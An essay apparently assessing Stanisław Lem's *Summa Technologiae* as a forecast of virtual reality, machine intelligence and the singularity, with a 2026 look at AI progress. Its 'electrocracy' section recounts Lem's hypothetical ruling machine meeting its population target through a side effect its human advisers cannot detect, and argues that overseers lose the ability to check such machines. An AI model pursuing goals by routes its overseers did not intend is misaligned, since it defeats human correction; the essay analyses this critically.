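Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* came out in 1964, the same year as the *Summa*. In it, researchers run a simulated city to test public opinion, and the inhabitants do not know they are simulated. The hero discovers that his own world is a simulation too. The novel is closer to the larger question Lem postponed, about creating realities for beings who live inside them, than to the phantomat, which surrounds one real person with imitations. Lem had already tried something like Galouye's idea in a story of the early 1960s about a Professor Corcoran, who keeps electronic brains in boxes and feeds them the sensations of a world they take to be real.

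Some of the hardware also predated the book. In 1962 the American film-maker Morton Heilig patented the Sensorama, a booth that combined three-dimensional film with wind, smells and a shaking seat. It played recordings, so Lem would not have counted it. In 1961 engineers at the electronics company Philco built the Headsight, a helmet that let the wearer turn a distant camera by turning their head. This was a simple form of teletaxy, which Lem named three years later. Ivan Sutherland, an American computer scientist, described an "ultimate display" in 1965 and demonstrated a headset in 1968 that redrew simple computer graphics as the wearer moved.

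Lem's better claim is therefore to the analysis of virtual reality, since he invented neither the artificial world nor the equipment. Before Sutherland's headset existed, he used feedback to distinguish virtual reality from film. He then worked through what such a machine would do to knowledge, crime and personal identity. None of the forerunners above offers a similar argument.

### How accurate was he?

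Lem's phantomatics matches modern virtual reality most clearly in its interactivity. A modern headset tracks the wearer's head and draws whatever they are facing, much as Lem's machine does in the throne room. Lem also expected phantomatics to prepare doctors, pilots and engineers for disasters without anyone getting hurt, and thought this might matter more than entertainment. Surgeons and astronauts now practise in virtual reality. For pilots, though, he was extending an existing method, since air forces had trained them in mechanical simulators during the Second World War.

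Lem described something like a headset. Chapter 6 includes an "anti-eye", a pair of elaborate spectacles that send a picture through the pupil, with one element for each light-sensitive cell in the retina. Livingston contrasts headsets, which use the eyes and ears, with Lem's direct stimulation of the nerves, though the anti-eye falls between the two. Lem considered it feasible but too crude for a full phantomat. He also insisted that the wearer be able to refocus between near and distant objects. Meta's Quest 3 (2023) and Apple's Vision Pro (2024) still don't allow this, because they place the whole image at a fixed optical distance.

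Headsets fail other tests too. They have weight, leave out most of touch and smell, and can make wearers sick by showing movement that the inner ear does not detect. Wearers can also take them off, whereas Lem's definition requires a world with no exit. The squats test no longer works, but only because people in headsets use their own legs.

One of Lem's less noticed mistakes was to call a phantomatic world "a world of total solitude", which two real people could no more share than a dream. People have shared virtual worlds almost from the start. W Industries, the firm he cited against Kołakowski, had an arcade game in 1991 in which several players hunted one another.

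Only medical devices supply experience directly to the nervous system, and they supply only fragments. The best example is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve electrically and which more than a million people have received. Experimental implants in the visual cortex have let blind volunteers see points of light and recognise some simple shapes. Implants can also carry signals out of the brain. In 2024 a paralysed man with an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-interface company, began moving a computer cursor by thinking about it. That implant has about a thousand electrodes, while a single optic nerve has about a million fibres. Both halves of Lem's loop exist in 2026, but no device can put a person on the veranda, and nothing resembles cerebromatics, his term for the wholesale remaking of a person.

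Teletaxy has been more successful, in drones and in robots that surgeons operate from a distance. Lem saw that signal delay would limit its range, and put the maximum at a dozen or so thousand kilometres. A radio signal takes about 0.08 seconds to travel 12,000 kilometres and back. Headset designers aim for about 0.02 seconds between a movement and the change in the picture, so his limit was somewhat too high.

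Lem also thought that a phantomat for travel would be far easier to build than one that could produce convincing people, and he suggested that a customer who suspected an illusion should talk to a famous philosopher. In 1991 he still thought machines could not hold an ordinary conversation. Language models can now pass for human in many exchanges, but no machine can yet simulate a convincing walk in the Rockies, with the wind and the uneven ground.

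## Did Lem foresee artificial intelligence and the singularity?

In the *Summa*, Lem introduces thinking machines as the answer to a shortage of scientists. He writes at the start of Chapter 4 that the number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century. Bacteria on a dish multiply like that only until they run short of food, and Lem thought science would run short of people. At the then-current rate, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years, and further growth would require more scientists than there were people.

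### The information barrier

Lem describes science as a channel that carries information from the world to civilisation. Each scientist adds a little capacity, but scientists' discoveries raise new questions, which take more scientists to answer. Once nobody is left to recruit, the channel stops widening while the information keeps coming, and civilisation has reached what he calls the information barrier. He says returns were already falling because the number of scientists doubled every ten years and the number of discoveries only every thirty. Over thirty years, that means eight times as many scientists make twice as many discoveries, so each scientist makes a quarter as many as before.

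Concentrating on the most promising research wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows in advance which research will lead to discoveries. Lem compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, and warns that someone who buys half the tickets might win nothing. In a fair draw, the probability of that has about three hundred zeros after the decimal point. The comparison works better if the prizes come in clusters, since a civilisation that gives up a whole field loses every discovery in it.

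Lem was careless with other numbers too. He predicted that the number of journals would grow from 100,000 to a million by 2000, although his own growth rate gives about half a million. But his argument depends only on the general shape of the curve. He expected growth to start levelling off in thirty to seventy years, which means between 1994 and 2034 if he wrote that sentence for the first edition. He denied that he was predicting the fall of civilisation.

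Lem treats what comes next as a game against nature with three possible results. A civilisation loses if it drops one field of research after another and becomes lopsided, able to survive a dying star, for example, but helpless in an epidemic. It draws if it shuts itself inside an artificial world and studies that instead. To win, it has to find a way to gain knowledge that does not depend on the number of human brains. Lem thinks artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number could not grow forever either.

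### Machines that nobody designs

One candidate for such foresight is the intelligence amplifier, an idea Lem took from William Ross Ashby, the builder of the Homeostat. The reasoning was that if one machine can make a worker a hundred times stronger, another might raise an IQ of 100 to 10,000. The figure can't be literal, since IQ scores rank people against one another. The difficulty with building an amplifier is that a programmer who specifies everything the machine will do also sets the limit of its intelligence.

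Lem proposes to get around this by building a black box, a system that people can use without knowing how it works inside. A man who jumps over a ditch does not calculate his trajectory first, although his nervous system does something equivalent. Lem also describes an experiment in which researchers fed powdered iron to ciliates (single-celled water creatures) and influenced their movements with a magnetic field. The result was a system with an input and an output, though nobody could have drawn a plan of its parts.

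The strongest evidence for the claim that Lem foresaw modern AI is that he preferred devices that work "more or less" to devices that follow strict logic, and that he welcomed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple shapes. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, argues that he anticipated deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. Engineers today do train networks whose inner workings they largely cannot explain. But the perceptron already existed, and Lem was reporting on it. He deserves credit for seeing its promise when many people doubted that machines could think.

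When he came to choose a method of his own, though, he turned away from brains. He thought an "electric superbrain" was the obvious idea and the wrong one, because chromosomes store information more densely than brains do. So in chapter 7 he proposes information farming, which would work roughly like this:

1. Chemists make trillions of large molecules that change over time, each in its own way.
2. A device that Lem calls a sieve observes some real process and records its state in molecular form.
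3. Molecules whose own state matches the record go on to the next sieve, and the rest drop out. After many rounds, the survivors develop in step with the process and so predict it.
4. A second generation of molecules models the first, with each molecule leaving out different details. Those that leave out something important make bad predictions and drop out too.
5. If the survivors have practically the same structure, that structure is a theory of the whole class of processes.

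Lem replaces survival of the best adapted with a new rule, "that which expresses the environment most adequately survives". Training a neural network also involves making predictions, comparing them with data and keeping what works, although engineers adjust the numbers in a network rather than breeding molecules. Lem's proposal has two large gaps. Human scientists still have to choose the first set of variables, and nobody knew how to make the molecules. Lem admits the second gap, comparing himself to a master who taught dragon-fighting to a pupil who could never find a dragon.

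Brown quotes the *Summa*'s most famous remark on the subject, that the language of chromosomes "constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies", and Billings paraphrases it. Brown dates the remark to 1964, but it comes from the conclusion, which Lem dated August 1966.

The comparison that reviewers draw between "ariadnology" and search engines is harder to assess. Prisco explains the word as a guide to the labyrinth of knowledge that people have already assembled, while Billings, in Nautilus, equates it with search-engine optimisation, which is a different task, that of getting a page noticed. Neither cites a passage from Lem. Zylinska uses the word in her introduction, but it does not appear in Lem's pages on the information barrier or information farming, where a reader would expect it. A better guide to existing knowledge would not get a civilisation past the barrier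 anyway, because Lem was worried about the research that nobody would have time to do.

### Government by black box

Lem was much less hopeful about putting such machines in charge of people. He starts with the management theorist Stafford Beer's proposal for a steel mill with an electronic "brain" that would respond to every change in prices, supplies and demand to keep the business alive. Lem asks whether it should be allowed to ruin its competitors to do so. Beer left moral questions to a board of owners, but Lem replies that a machine that lays off workers is already making moral decisions. If several companies had such machines, one of them could wreck a country's economy by doing its job too well.

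The natural remedy is a bigger machine to regulate the others, and Lem calls the result "electrocracy". He imagines that this machine must keep the standard of living high and sees population growth as a threat. It learns of a harmless chemical that reduces fertility and decides to put it in the drinking water, but its human advisers stop it. Later it notices that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay. The advisers test the medicine on animals, find no effect on fertility, and let the machine promote it. But the medicine causes a mutation that reduces fertility when combined with another mutation, which is caused by a treatment for baldness. The tests miss this effect because the animals have not received the baldness treatment. The machine has found a correlation that serves its goal, without deceiving anyone or knowing anything about genes.

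Lem adds that after a century, prosperity might turn out to have come with a short tail on every sixth child. He concludes that any social order that relies on a "ruling machine" is undesirable. He thinks people may use machines to model society and handle particular tasks, but should make the decisions themselves. AI researchers now study many cases of the same basic problem, in which a system meets the target it was given in a way its makers did not want. Lem credits Norbert Wiener with the warning. His own contribution was to work out why human oversight might fail even when the machine hides nothing. These pages are also the best reply to Frelik's complaint that the book ignores economics, since Lem's argument includes private owners, profits and unemployment.

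Later in the chapter Lem doubts that people could keep to his conclusion. A human controller checking a machine's economic plan with more variables than anyone can follow would need a second machine. If the two machines' answers match, he has added nothing, and if they differ, he can only toss a coin. Lem calls a law against machines too complex for people to check "pure fiction", because a complicated economy would need them. He thinks people would keep the right to overrule the machines but would learn, after some painful lessons, not to use it.

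The later passage may have been written after 1964. It mentions a power cut that stopped lifts and subway trains in Manhattan "a few years ago", which was probably the blackout of November 1965. The pages on electrocracy look older, since they describe President Kennedy's failed attempt to extend public health care as current news.

### Was it the singularity?

Discussions of the singularity usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge developed the idea in his 1993 essay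 *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought nobody could usefully predict what would follow.

Lem agrees with them that machines could surpass human understanding. He rejects the idea that people will always be able to follow a cleverer machine, as pupils follow a teacher. If a machine produced a theory too complicated for anyone to understand, it could offer simpler versions, but he expects even these to be too hard. He compares the machine to a sage who brings a king a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, all of which are too much for the king.

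In Lem's sections on the amplifier, the regulators and information farming, no machine designs a cleverer successor, which is the central step in Good's argument. Lem's regulators do learn from their mistakes, and he writes that they will take over more and more of society "in the course of their own evolution", but his machines gain power because people keep needing them for one more task. If a passage on self-improving machines turned up elsewhere in the 2013 translation, someone would still have to find it in the 1964 edition before concluding that Lem had the idea before Good.

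Good and Vinge expected progress to speed up, whereas Lem brings in machines because he expects it to slow down. Vinge describes a fairly sudden break, but in the *Summa* people lose control gradually, for their own good, and might hardly notice.

Prisco credits Lem with a "sober, grim concept of technological singularity" and compares it with Vinge's, but he relies on quotations from pages where Lem is making a different point. One quotation is about people gaining control over their own bodies. In another, Lem expects dangers "that we cannot even imagine today", which sounds like Vinge. Prisco ends the quotation there, but Lem goes on in the same sentence to rule out a return of medieval demons in technical form, and a few lines earlier he says that thinking machines will not revolt.

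Billings makes a better case because he follows Lem's argument from the barrier onwards. In his reading, people can, paradoxically, keep control of their fate only by handing it to minds far more powerful than their own. That fits the human controller tossing his coin, but not information farming, which Lem proposed as a way to get knowledge from nature without any brain, "human or electronic". Billings also leaves out the draw, in which a civilisation retreats into its own artificial world. Still, he is right that for Lem the singularity would be "less an opportunity than a question mark".

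Lem's ideas and the American ones probably developed separately. Majewski calls the similarities between Lem and the American posthumanists, who hope to overcome human biology with technology, significant but "in fact accidental". Lem foresaw the singularity only in a loose sense. He foresaw that people might come to depend on machines they could not understand, but he did not describe the feedback loop that is supposed to produce an intelligence explosion.

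### The view from 2026

Auerbach wrote in the Los Angeles Review of Books in May 2013 that real machine intelligence had proved "exceedingly difficult if not impossible". He said his laptop was a million times faster than ENIAC, a 1940s computer, "but little smarter". His view was reasonable at the time but is now plainly wrong. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The same month, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

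AI has also improved quickly at ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

Lem's information barrier has a partial counterpart in scientific publishing. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, says that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions reached a new record of 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times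 Higher Education, November 2026). Lem was right that science could produce more than people can absorb. But he expected a shortage of people to do the research, whereas arXiv is short of people to check it, and machines, which were meant to be the remedy, have made that shortage worse.

The general slowdown is harder to find, at least in AI itself. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by the research group METR (November 2026), analysed OpenAI's figures on how badly its models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR calculated that this error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although the usual trends would suggest a slowdown. The figures come from one company and measure prediction, so they are weak evidence about the pace of discovery in fields such as biology. They also do not refute Lem, who expected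 science to slow down only if nobody found a way to automate it. If AI keeps speeding up research, civilisation will have won Lem's game without clearly hitting the barrier.

The biggest thing Lem missed is that machines could learn from what people have written. The nearest thing in the *Summa* is a thought experiment about a planet-sized gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers, which Brown compares to a chatbot. Lem's test is to tell it a joke and later ask it to repeat the joke in its own words. The gramophone fails, and its designer has to add memory and reasoning until it becomes a thinking machine. A language model passes the test easily, but it learned to do so by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human text, a method Lem did not consider. Brown looks for language models in Lem's fiction, for example in the poetry-writing machine of *The Cyberiad*.

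This omission affected his other forecasts. Lem thought people would have to learn a new language to read a machine's theories, but AI systems now write in human languages. His image of the king and his camels also looks too gloomy so far, at least in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Lem also thought nobody would have much reason to give machines humanlike personalities, but companies now do this for products with hundreds of millions of users.

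### Lem and the end of the world

In *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata* ("AI, or Scenarios for the End of the World"), published in the Polish weekly *Polityka* in September 2026, the journalist Wojciech Orliński (2026) observes that people looking at a chat window find it hard to believe that AI could kill them, and that researchers avoid explaining how or why it would. He says that Lem described long ago how it could happen. He even thinks it safe to assume that Lem inspired the researchers' warnings, because people in Silicon Valley read him and some leading AI researchers, such as Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki, are Polish. This is weak evidence, and Billings found that hardly anyone at the 2007 Singularity Summit, where people were already discussing such dangers, knew Lem's work.

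Orliński warns that much of Lem's fiction was a joke, including a story about washing machines that grow too clever, and turns to *Golem XIV*, whose supercomputer gives its lectures in about 2026. That choice is also difficult, because the book says, in a passage Brown quotes, that Golem has no interest in power and that humanity is therefore in no danger of a takeover by such machines.

The *Summa* describes a more plausible danger, from machines that people have put in charge of something important and can no longer check. The caption to *Polityka*'s illustration lists things that computer networks now control, including air traffic, nuclear power stations and the chemical composition of tap water. Lem's regulator also aimed to change what was in the water, but not to harm anyone.
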